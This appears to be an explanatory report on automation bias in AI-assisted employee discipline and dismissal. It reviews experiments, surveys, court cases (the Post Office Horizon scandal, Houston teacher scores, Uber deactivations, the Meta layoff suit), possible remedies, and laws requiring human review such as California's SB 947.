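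Managers may also consult an AI because they are already suspicious. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and co-authors in which some people always saw a lie detector's verdict and others could choose whether to see it. Those who chose to see it were more likely to follow its accusations. Perhaps people who suspected a lie were more likely to ask, or asking made them feel more obliged to follow the advice. Either would be worrying if a manager asked an AI whether an employee's excuse was true.

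### Do people use an algorithm to avoid blame?

A manager might defer to an AI to avoid feeling responsible for the outcome. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a theory that automation acts as a "moral buffer", making people feel less responsible because the machine seems to be in charge. If so, we would expect managers to be more eager to hand over dismissals than more pleasant decisions.

*Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) reports an online experiment with 288 students and young professionals, most of them German. Participants played an executive who had to predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Some learned that engineers with low predictions would be dismissed, and others that engineers with high predictions would be promoted. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm. Some first saw the algorithm make ten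 practice predictions, along with the correct answers.

The table shows how many people left the predictions to the algorithm.

| Decision | Had not seen the algorithm's predictions | Had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 22 of 77 (29%) | 6 of 59 (10%) |
| Dismissal | 25 of 81 (31%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

Overall, 25% of people delegated dismissals and 21% delegated promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 35%, but not a rise of five points, so it can't rule out a modest effect. Participants also had little blame to avoid, since they never had to face an engineer they had dismissed.

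Seeing the algorithm's mistakes had a clearer effect, cutting delegation from 30% to 15%. The algorithm's predictions were about as accurate as the participants' own, so they lost little accuracy by refusing to delegate. Other experiments have also found people reluctant to delegate decisions that affect someone else. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) describes several, including a laboratory study in which Gogoll and Uhl found a strong aversion to delegating such decisions to an algorithm.

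A manager who hopes an AI will take the blame may also be disappointed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people considered cases where a team's work had a morally bad outcome. They held a human member more responsible when the other teammate was an AI rather than a person. The researchers suggest that this depends on how much autonomy people think each teammate has. People who see the AI as a tool, for instance, have nobody else to blame.

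That result concerns how people assign blame after something has gone wrong. It doesn't show how responsible a manager feels when she makes the decision, and that feeling would affect how carefully she checks the advice. She could feel less responsible because of the AI and still be blamed more.

How responsible a manager feels may depend on what the software lets her do. In *Don't blame me* (2026), researchers varied how many actions people could choose from when overseeing an automated system. The number affected both how accurate their decisions were and how morally responsible they thought the overseer was. The experiment was not about management, but dismissal software could raise the same issue. If it offers only "approve" and "reject", a manager who thinks the evidence is incomplete has no option that matches her view.

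A manager may also care how her use of AI looks to others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI when the HR managers evaluating them could see how much they used it. Some of these workers later ranked 20 others by how many correct answers they expected each to give in a second job, and earned money for accurate rankings. They sometimes placed a worker above one who had been ten percentage points more accurate but had relied more on AI. That could be sensible if accuracy achieved with AI is weaker evidence of a worker's own ability.

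The experiment tested how people rate workers who use AI. It did not test how managers use AI to rate workers. But if a manager expects her superiors to think the same way, she has a reason to overrule sound advice so that she seems to be using her own judgement. She might also follow the AI's advice and describe the decision as entirely her own, and an appeal panel reading her account would then not know there was any AI advice to question.

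## What has happened when employers relied on software to discipline or dismiss?

The dismissal experiments used imaginary teachers and engineers, but court judgments and employers' records describe people who lost their jobs. These judgments and records are less useful for explaining why a manager followed a machine, because nobody assigned managers to different systems and many managers had their own reasons for wanting someone dismissed.

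### How common are these tools?

The broadest figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about "algorithmic management", meaning software that does part of a manager's job. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results, and a later brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, summarises the report.

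The survey covered 15 uses of software, such as setting work schedules, tracking location and rewarding good performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had software for at least one of them, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures don't measure how many firms use AI to judge people, because a simple scheduling program counts and many of the tools involve no AI. Only 35% of managers in the European countries and 11% in Japan reported tools for evaluating workers. Across the six countries, 14% reported tools for penalising poor performance and 23% reported tools for rewarding good performance.

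Managers who used the software mostly liked it, and 60% said it had improved their decisions, though the survey had no way to check this. The most common complaint, from 28%, was that nobody knew who was accountable when a decision was wrong. Another 27% said they couldn't follow the software's reasoning, which would make its mistakes hard to spot.

In 2026, the trade publication HR Dive reported that 59% of managers who use AI at work consult it when deciding whom to lay off, and 58% when deciding whom to fire. The figures come from ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026). The company, which offers résumé templates to job seekers, commissioned an online survey of 1,000 managers at American companies with more than 500 employees.

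HR Dive didn't mention that the survey included only managers who already used AI to help make decisions about the people who reported to them, so the 59% can't show how common the practice is among managers in general. An earlier survey of 1,342 American managers, Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, gives a rough idea. About six in ten relied on AI for decisions about their reports, and 66% of those used it for layoffs, which implies about 40% of the whole sample. That figure may cover very different uses. As Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out, some managers may have used AI to organise data for performance reviews, while others may have asked ChatGPT whom to lay off next.

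In the 2026 survey, 43% of managers said they had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision that no person reviewed. If that is a share of all 1,000 managers, it would be nearly three quarters of those who use AI for layoffs, which is hard to believe. Some may have been thinking of times when AI only drafted an initial list. Among managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions, 80% had let it decide alone, compared with 14% of those who were not very confident. Managers' confidence in AI is different from how confident the AI sounded. They may have become confident because they had used it without noticing any problems.

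ResumeTemplates.com also found that 91% would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with. But a manager who never opens the file may not notice that a recommendation is wrong, so she could truthfully give the same answer and still accept it.

### What would count as automation bias in a real case?

A manager who follows software that is wrong shows automation bias only if she could have recognized the error and was free to act on it. Other situations can look the same from the outside. She may have had no access to the data behind the output, or no authority to disagree with it. She may also have wanted to get rid of the employee and welcomed the output as a reason to do so.

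The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training a manager to be more sceptical won't help if her employer doesn't let her act on her doubts, and giving her better access to the data won't help if she doesn't want to look at it.

### Why did the Post Office believe Horizon?

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran most of the branches. Horizon recorded their sales, deposits and withdrawals and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and usually demanded repayment.

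Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, a fault led one branch to record an £8,000 cash transfer four times. Horizon therefore counted £32,000 in cash and showed a shortfall of £24,000.

The Post Office's auditors and investigators acted on such figures. The Post Office suspended sub-postmasters, ended their contracts, sued them and prosecuted many of them without the police or the state prosecution service. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data.

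There was plenty of contrary evidence. Sub-postmasters rang the helpline about shortfalls they couldn't explain, and Fujitsu's engineers kept records of faults. In the case of Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, the Post Office's own investigator reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, then dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

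In December 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters had sued the Post Office, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its early version was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

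Automation bias may explain how some of the auditors behaved. An auditor who found a gap between Horizon's figure and the cash in the safe had two sources to compare, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did, but unlike them he had no reliable gauge. The cash count was accurate, and the error was in Horizon's figure for how much there should be. To discover that, he would have needed Fujitsu's detailed transaction records, which the Post Office could request but often didn't. An investigator who could have asked for those records but assumed he didn't need them would be a good example of automation bias.

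Automation bias is a poor explanation for what happened higher up. In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. According to a note of the meeting, if the bug became widely known, it could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. Whoever wrote that had noticed the evidence against Horizon and was worried about its consequences. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, the inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, similarly found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept up the fiction that its data was always accurate.

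The law made this easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament removed that requirement while the Post Office was still installing Horizon, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could rarely do so, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. Horizon also had no button for disputing a shortfall, and many sub-postmasters signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next morning. The Post Office then prosecuted some of them for false accounting.

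### Could Houston's schools have checked their teachers' scores?

The Houston Independent School District in Texas used a system from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to her pupils' test results. Such "value-added" systems predict how pupils will do from their earlier results and compare the prediction with what happened. A simplified version of the score is:

score = (average actual result − average predicted result) / standard error

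The standard error measures how much the average would vary by chance. Suppose a teacher has 25 pupils whose results typically differ from the predictions by 10 points. The standard error is 10/√25, or 2 points. If her pupils average 4 points below the predictions, her score is −4/2, or −2, and a district might label her ineffective.

About 2.3% of exactly average teachers would score −2 or lower in any given year through bad luck. In a district with 3,000 equally good teachers, that is about 70 people. A principal who had watched one of them teach might well have reason to think the label was wrong.

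But Houston's principals had little room to act on such doubts. The district had set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers whom the system rated ineffective. If the system was wrong about more than 15% of them, meeting that goal meant removing teachers who deserved to stay. The teachers also alleged that the district pressed administrators to match their classroom ratings to the scores. If so, the ratings would no longer have been independent of the scores.

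A group of teachers and their union sued. In May 2017, federal judge Stephen Smith let one of their main claims, that the district had denied them a fair procedure, go to trial. SAS treated its calculations as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could verify the scores, and the district had not audited them. Errors were also hard to correct. The system compared teachers with one another, and the district said that changing one teacher's data would therefore mean rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's results.

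Smith rejected the teachers' other main arguments. In his view, the Constitution allows a government to use a blunt tool as long as it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. He did not find that any particular teacher's score was wrong. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

Lack of access and authority explains this case better than automation bias does. The principal couldn't check the calculation because nobody would show it to her, and she may have gone along with a dismissal she disagreed with because of the district's goal. The people who set that goal chose to rely heavily on scores they couldn't check, and they may have trusted the system too much. But they also wanted to remove weak teachers faster, and a numerical target let them do it without arguing over each case.

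### Did anyone at Uber really review the drivers?

Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud, such as drivers manipulating its app. It accused several drivers from Britain and Portugal of fraud and deactivated their accounts. For a driver who depends on the app, deactivation has much the same effect as dismissal. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

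European data protection law restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, so the courts had to decide whether people had really been involved. Uber said that specialists in Kraków had examined the software's signals before deactivating any driver. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human involvement in the disputed fraud deactivations had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, or that anyone had talked to the drivers before the decision.

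Contrary evidence in such a case would have come mainly from the drivers. A route that the software flags as fraudulent might have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who changed his mind, but a reviewer who sees only the software's signals can't know that. The appeal court ordered Uber to explain the decisions well enough for the drivers to challenge them, but did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers an adequate explanation and imposed €584,000 in penalties.

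On the same day, the Court of Appeal ruled on a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. That case was mainly about what information drivers could obtain about themselves, including Ola's scores for how likely they were to commit fraud and the deductions it made from their earnings. It is evidence that software affected drivers' pay and work, but we can learn less from it about how a reviewer responds to a recommendation to dismiss.

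The ruling doesn't establish whether automation bias led Uber's reviewers to approve the deactivations. It could have, if they had enough information to question the software and didn't. They may instead have seen too little to question it, or been told to approve anything that met certain criteria. Uber may also have preferred a quick check because a thorough one, with a conversation in each case, would cost more.

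The court considered whether Uber had proved that its review was meaningful, not why the reviewers agreed with the software. To understand why they agreed, we would need to know how often they overruled the software when it was wrong, not just how often they agreed with it.

### Did AI choose whom Meta laid off?

The most recent and least settled case involves Meta, which announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of those selected sued anonymously in federal court in California on 13 July. They allege that Meta chose whom to cut using internal AI systems, monitoring of keystrokes and activity, records of how much employees used AI, and algorithmically assisted performance rankings. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, they say this disproportionately selected people who had taken medical,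 parental or family leave. Meta says the claims have no basis in fact and that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI."

The plaintiffs claim that Meta's scores failed to allow for leave. Suppose one employee completes ten projects a month but is on leave for five months of the year, while a colleague completes eight a month all year. The first finishes 70 projects and the second 96. A ranking by annual total puts the first employee lower, although she does more in each month she works. Nobody has established how Meta calculated the scores or how much they mattered.

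The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the layoffs while they pursued their claims in the private arbitration that their contracts require. On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits, but that arbitrators could compensate most of their losses later, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* reports that he made an exception for four people because their visas depended on their jobs, and gave Meta until 23 July to explain why it had chosen each of them.

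The plaintiffs then sought a preliminary injunction, which would last longer. Meta opposed it, arguing that they could seek the same relief in the arbitrations they had already begun (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said they were unlikely to get the injunction because the evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). He thought arbitration was the better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoffs. This is consistent with his July order, because a claim can raise serious questions without being likely to succeed. Neither the order nor his remarks decided whether AI selected anyone unlawfully.

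Meta's statement that the decisions were "made by people" could be true whether its managers relied too much on scores that ignored leave or barely looked at the scores. A manager who approves a list after a glance at the rankings has made the decision, and so has one who spends a week on each name.

The complaint points to several explanations. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes its claim that Meta did not compile the list through "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". If that is right, the managers with the best evidence against the rankings had no say, so they can't have shown automation bias. The suit also alleges that a manager warned one employee that taking medical leave would get him selected for layoff. That would suggest someone knew how leave would count and let it happen, which is closer to intent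 than to misplaced trust. Automation bias would fit best if the people who approved the list knew who had been on leave, had the power to adjust for it, and assumed the rankings already did so.

The plaintiffs can't easily find out which of these happened. NDTV's *Meta Lawsuit Shows That If AI Fires You, Proving It Is The Hard Part* quotes Orrick as saying "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Arbitration is confidential, so even if an arbitrator establishes how Meta used AI, other employees and researchers may never find out. CNA's *US judge won't block Meta from laying off workers* says the case appears to be the first to challenge a major American company's alleged use of AI in layoffs.

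### Why can't these cases show whether tone mattered?

None of the four cases depended on the tone of an AI's advice. Horizon produced a cash figure, Houston's system a rating and Uber's software a fraud warning. The Meta suit describes rankings, which are also scores, although it mentions an AI assistant too. There is no evidence that any of these systems comforted a manager or expressed sympathy for the person being dismissed.

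A number can still seem certain. A shortfall of £24,000 looks the same on the screen whether someone has stolen the money or the computer has counted a transfer four times. Managers might have asked more questions if Horizon had shown a range, or a message that the same transfer appeared more than once, but nobody tested such a version against the existing one. The Post Office's lawyers and managers also insisted for years that Horizon was reliable, and their confidence may have influenced an investigator more than anything on the screen did.

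More scandals of the same kind would not show whether software that sounds certain misleads managers. Suppose 90% of all personnel software presents its results without any expression of doubt. About 90% of the scandals would then involve such software even if the presentation had no effect on anyone. To learn whether it had an effect, we would also need to know about the cases that went well. These rarely leave a public record, because nobody sues when a reviewer confirms a correct fraud warning or throws out a wrong one.

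An employer could produce better evidence from its own records. It could keep its disciplinary software's recommendations unchanged but introduce more cautious wording at different times in different places, just as the companies studied by Hoffman and colleagues staggered the introduction of their hiring test. It would have to record each manager's view before and after the advice, and which files the manager opened. Independent investigators would need to examine a random sample of cases, including those where the manager and the software agreed, because errors they shared would otherwise go undetected.

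## What reduces undue deference to AI advice?

A useful remedy makes a manager reject more of an AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. Some experiments measure only one of these effects, and others measure how carefully people check the advice, on the assumption that more careful checking leads to better decisions.

### Do warnings help people choose better?

A warning is probably the cheapest remedy. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested one in a hiring experiment. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played human resources professionals filling two vacancies. For each, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated how well each applicant suited the job.

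For each vacancy, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by clicking past the first screen to the applicants' profiles.

Everyone read a description of the dashboard. One group also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

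| | No extra instruction | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first vacancy | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen, first vacancy (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second vacancy (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more and feel better about their decisions, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. One reason may be that it gave no guidance on where to look. For the second vacancy, checking increased significantly only for transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personalities, which could not reveal the dashboard's mistakes. The task was also fairly easy, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people per group the experiment could have missed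 a modest benefit.

Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on their checking or their choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them. They also cite research in which people did better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. In a flight simulator, Skitka and co-authors reduced automation bias by making people responsible for their accuracy or overall performance. Still, adding "You are responsible for the final decision" to dismissal software probably won't have much effect.

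The researchers also varied how much the first screen summarised, showing some people a single percentage for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single percentage spent less time on that screen (106 seconds against 181 for the first vacancy), but they checked the other pages just as much and chose equally good applicants. These results don't support the abstract's recommendation to use less aggregated data to improve decisions.

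Warnings worked better in a task where people could easily see that the AI was wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify images of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled all ten samples in which 40% of the cells were dark. Students who knew nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those ten, those who had read that it was right 80% of the time misclassified 20%, and those who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13%. Neither message led to more errors on samples that the AI labelled correctly.

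A good remedy should produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between "20% wrong" and no information was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials, and the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant. In another of their experiments, students who had read a general warning still made more errors than students who had no AI.

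These students could also easily check the AI's answer by looking at the cells, but a manager who doubts an AI's advice about an employee may have no easy way to find the right answer. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, a warning about discrimination seemed to have little effect on how often professionals followed the AI.

### What can managers learn from an AI's past mistakes?

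People may learn more from mistakes they experience than from mistakes they read about. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments by Bahner and co-authors in which people checked a decision aid more carefully after it had sometimes failed during training. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that employers could plant errors in their software and point them out when users miss them. That would be reasonable in practice files, but a planted error in a real dismissal case could lead to someone losing their job.

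Seeing an AI make mistakes can lead managers to distrust it in general. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a research review, reports that people may then prefer human advice even when the AI usually does better. In Maasland and Weißmüller's experiment on promotions and dismissals, seeing an algorithm's mistakes halved the share of people who delegated to it, although the algorithm was about as accurate as they were.

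Knowing how often an AI is wrong may not help much either. In the tissue experiment, the students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate most accurately (22%, when the true figure was 17%), yet they followed its mistakes most often.

Feedback might work better if it showed managers which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 disciplinary cases, and 12 of its 20 errors are in the 20 cases that involve medical leave, so it is right on 40% of those cases and 90% of the others. A manager who knows this breakdown can scrutinize the 20 medical leave cases and still follow most of the AI's good advice, whereas the overall figure would give her no reason to treat those cases differently. None of these experiments tested this kind of feedback, and an employer could provide it only after investigating enough past cases to know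 which recommendations were wrong.

### Do explanations expose mistakes or hide them?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that an explanation can help a manager find the flaw in a recommendation, and some evidence that it can make a bad recommendation more convincing.

In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by working out which image was missing from a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time.

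| | Correct answers | Confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

When the students initially disagreed with the AI, always switching to its answer would have made them little more accurate. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 of these trials, which were the ones that mattered most. The published percentages imply that the AI was right on only about 52% of them, compared with roughly 50% for the students after they saw its answer. The students knew that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past, but that figure combined the results of two AI models and was not specific to these disagreements.

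Two further experiments compared types of support on questions that the AI got right six times out of ten. In one, 100 people solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer helped a lot, but adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option brought no significant further benefit. People who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes and those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, but with 20 people per group this difference was not statistically significant.

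In the other, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, and the results were very different.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

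The AI's own explanations reduced both overreliance and under-reliance. The people who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the support should fit the task. Written explanations suited verbal logic, while probabilities looked most promising for the visual puzzles. The researchers can't be sure why, because the two experiments also used different AI models. Perhaps people can follow a written argument step by step but struggle to match a paragraph to a picture.

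*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research covering five studies and 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, but an explanation of someone's misconduct may rest on a false fact. A manager can quickly check the claim that an employee missed shifts on 4, 11 and 19 March, but would need much longer to check that he has "a pattern of unreliability".

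### Should the manager decide before she sees the advice?

If a manager sees the AI's recommendation first, she may read the file looking for reasons to agree with it. *First Impressions* (2026) reports something similar in online shopping, where AI summaries influenced people most when they came before customers' reviews and often had no effect when they came afterwards. Showing the summary last protects people from a bad one, but it could also make them ignore a good one.

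Making someone record a judgement first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to stop and think. Another example is a forced pause, such as the "time-out" some doctors take before settling on a diagnosis. The best-known experiment on AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion followed it less often and were more accurate than those who saw it first, though they still followed it some of the time. A review by Raees and Papangelis lists cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. The methods it lists as having no effect include showing people an AI's uncertainty and giving explanations based on examples or on the features the AI used.

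A later experiment shows that the benefit can be fragile. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An AI's assessment matched the testimony in two cases and contradicted it in the third.

In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and could revise their answer, only 43.2% gave the right one, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the AI's assessment from the start. The counts imply that only 10 of the 74 people in the first group adopted the AI's answer outright, while 32 settled on "medium". If managers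 behave in the same way, a wrong recommendation to dismiss may turn a sound decision to take no action into an undeserved warning.

When the AI was right, 63.2% of participants who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen any advice. A manager who writes down her view before seeing the AI's advice and then refuses to reconsider it would lose that help.

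The manager's first view can still be useful, because it separates the cases where she and the AI agree from those where they don't. Suppose she is right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI on 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Cases | AI right | Manager right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 62 | 56 | 56 |
| They disagree | 38 | 24 | 14 |

Suppose a manager judges 100 cases and writes down her view of each before seeing the AI's advice. She gets 70 right alone and the AI gets 80 right, but the AI is right in only 63% of the 38 cases where they disagree. If she always defers to the AI, she gets 80 right. If she re-examines the disagreements and decides three quarters of them correctly, she gets about 84 or 85 right. Writing her view first therefore improves on always deferring only if she decides more than 63% of the disagreements correctly, and it won't reveal the six cases where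 both are wrong.

Cognitive forcing takes time, and people may resent it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?*, a paper on language models' roles in decisions, cites findings that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts. A manager who has to fill in the same box for every routine request may soon write the same words each time.

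### Is a number better than confident prose?

An employer could also change how the AI expresses confidence. The software could give a probability or show which parts of the case are uncertain, instead of stating "The evidence clearly supports dismissal".

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on high-stakes decisions, seeing the AI's confidence as a number helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no substantial difference. But in the experiment with law school questions, people who saw the AI's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer. The AI often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the numbers gave people little warning. Hedged wording, too, helps only when the hedges fall mainly on the wrong answers.

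When an AI's probabilities are informative, an employer could use them to choose which files get a second reader. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a rule that kept the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment and did not test it on new people, and it would be a poor way to decide a dismissal.

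Software may be unable to give a reliable probability that an employee's misconduct deserves dismissal, because few past cases have an agreed answer to test it against. A figure such as "87% likely to deserve dismissal" would then look more precise than it is. A warning that the file lacks the employee's account, or that two records conflict, would be more useful because the manager can look into either problem.

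### How might this work in a dismissal?

Suppose a company may dismiss an employee who has six unauthorised absences in the year after a final warning. A manager has to decide what to do about Ben, who received his warning in January. The software hides its recommendation until she has read the file and written a provisional view:

"He has had four unauthorised absences since January. He says two were for hospital appointments, but I haven't seen the letters. I would keep him on for now and ask for them. I would reconsider if the total reached six."

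The software then shows its recommendation to dismiss Ben for seven unauthorised absences, and lists the dates. Three of them are not in her note. She checks these and finds that on one, Ben missed a shift at another site, which she had overlooked. On the other two, he was on leave that his supervisor had approved, but nobody had updated the attendance system.

So the correct total is five. She writes that she accepts the missed shift, rejects the two days of approved leave, and still wants to see the hospital letters before deciding anything. If all three extra dates had been genuine, the total would have been seven, and she would have had to reconsider under her own note.

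If she had seen the recommendation first, she might have looked up the seven dates, confirmed that Ben was away on all of them, and approved the dismissal. Her own count gave her a reason to ask why the two totals differed. The list of dates also helped, because she could check each one. But the stated grounds may not be the real basis of the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that an AI's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

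None of the experiments above tested this procedure on managers deciding a dismissal. Each step is an extrapolation from other people and other tasks.

| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Write a provisional view | Members of the public judged defendants better before they saw wrong advice, but not significantly better once they had seen it |
| Read the AI's grounds | People answering logic questions corrected more of the AI's mistakes when it explained its answers |
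| Check the grounds against the records | The mostly student participants who opened more profiles chose better applicants, perhaps because careful people do both |
| Record reasons for agreeing or disagreeing | In research cited by *An Experimental Comparison*, asking people why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance, but telling participants in *Check the box!* that they would have to explain their choices had no effect |

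Warnings come closest of the remedies in this section to having been tested on their intended users, because the Commission's experiment included working HR professionals. *How Input Explanation and Bias Forewarning Shape Users’ Overreliance* (Gao, Xu and Liu, 2025) describes a plan to test warnings and explanations together, but for hiring rather than dismissal.

The procedure could also make managers too stubborn, as stating preferences in advance may have done to the Commission's professionals. That is a reason for managers to write down at the start what would change their minds.

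The extra work might take half an hour, a short time compared with what Ben could lose, but a recruiter with 200 applications could not do the same for each. To check whether the work is worth the time, independent reviewers could take a sample of files and compare how often managers changed a wrong provisional view to a right decision with how often they changed a right one to a wrong one.

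## Do laws that require a human decision-maker address the problem?

Lawmakers in California and the European Union have passed rules that require a person to take part when software affects someone's job. These rules stop software from dismissing people with nobody involved, but they reduce automation bias only if the person notices the software's mistakes and acts on them.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What a person must do | Status in early December 2026 |
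|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the decision, if the employer relied "primarily" on software | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Those that involve high-risk AI, including hiring and dismissal software | Oversee the system while remaining aware of automation bias | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly serious effects | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | In effect since 2018 |
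| EU Platform Work Directive | Suspension and dismissal of people who work through apps | Make the decision, and review it on request | Four of 27 countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 |

### What does California's new law require?

SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), allows this reviewer to use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it to make the decision.

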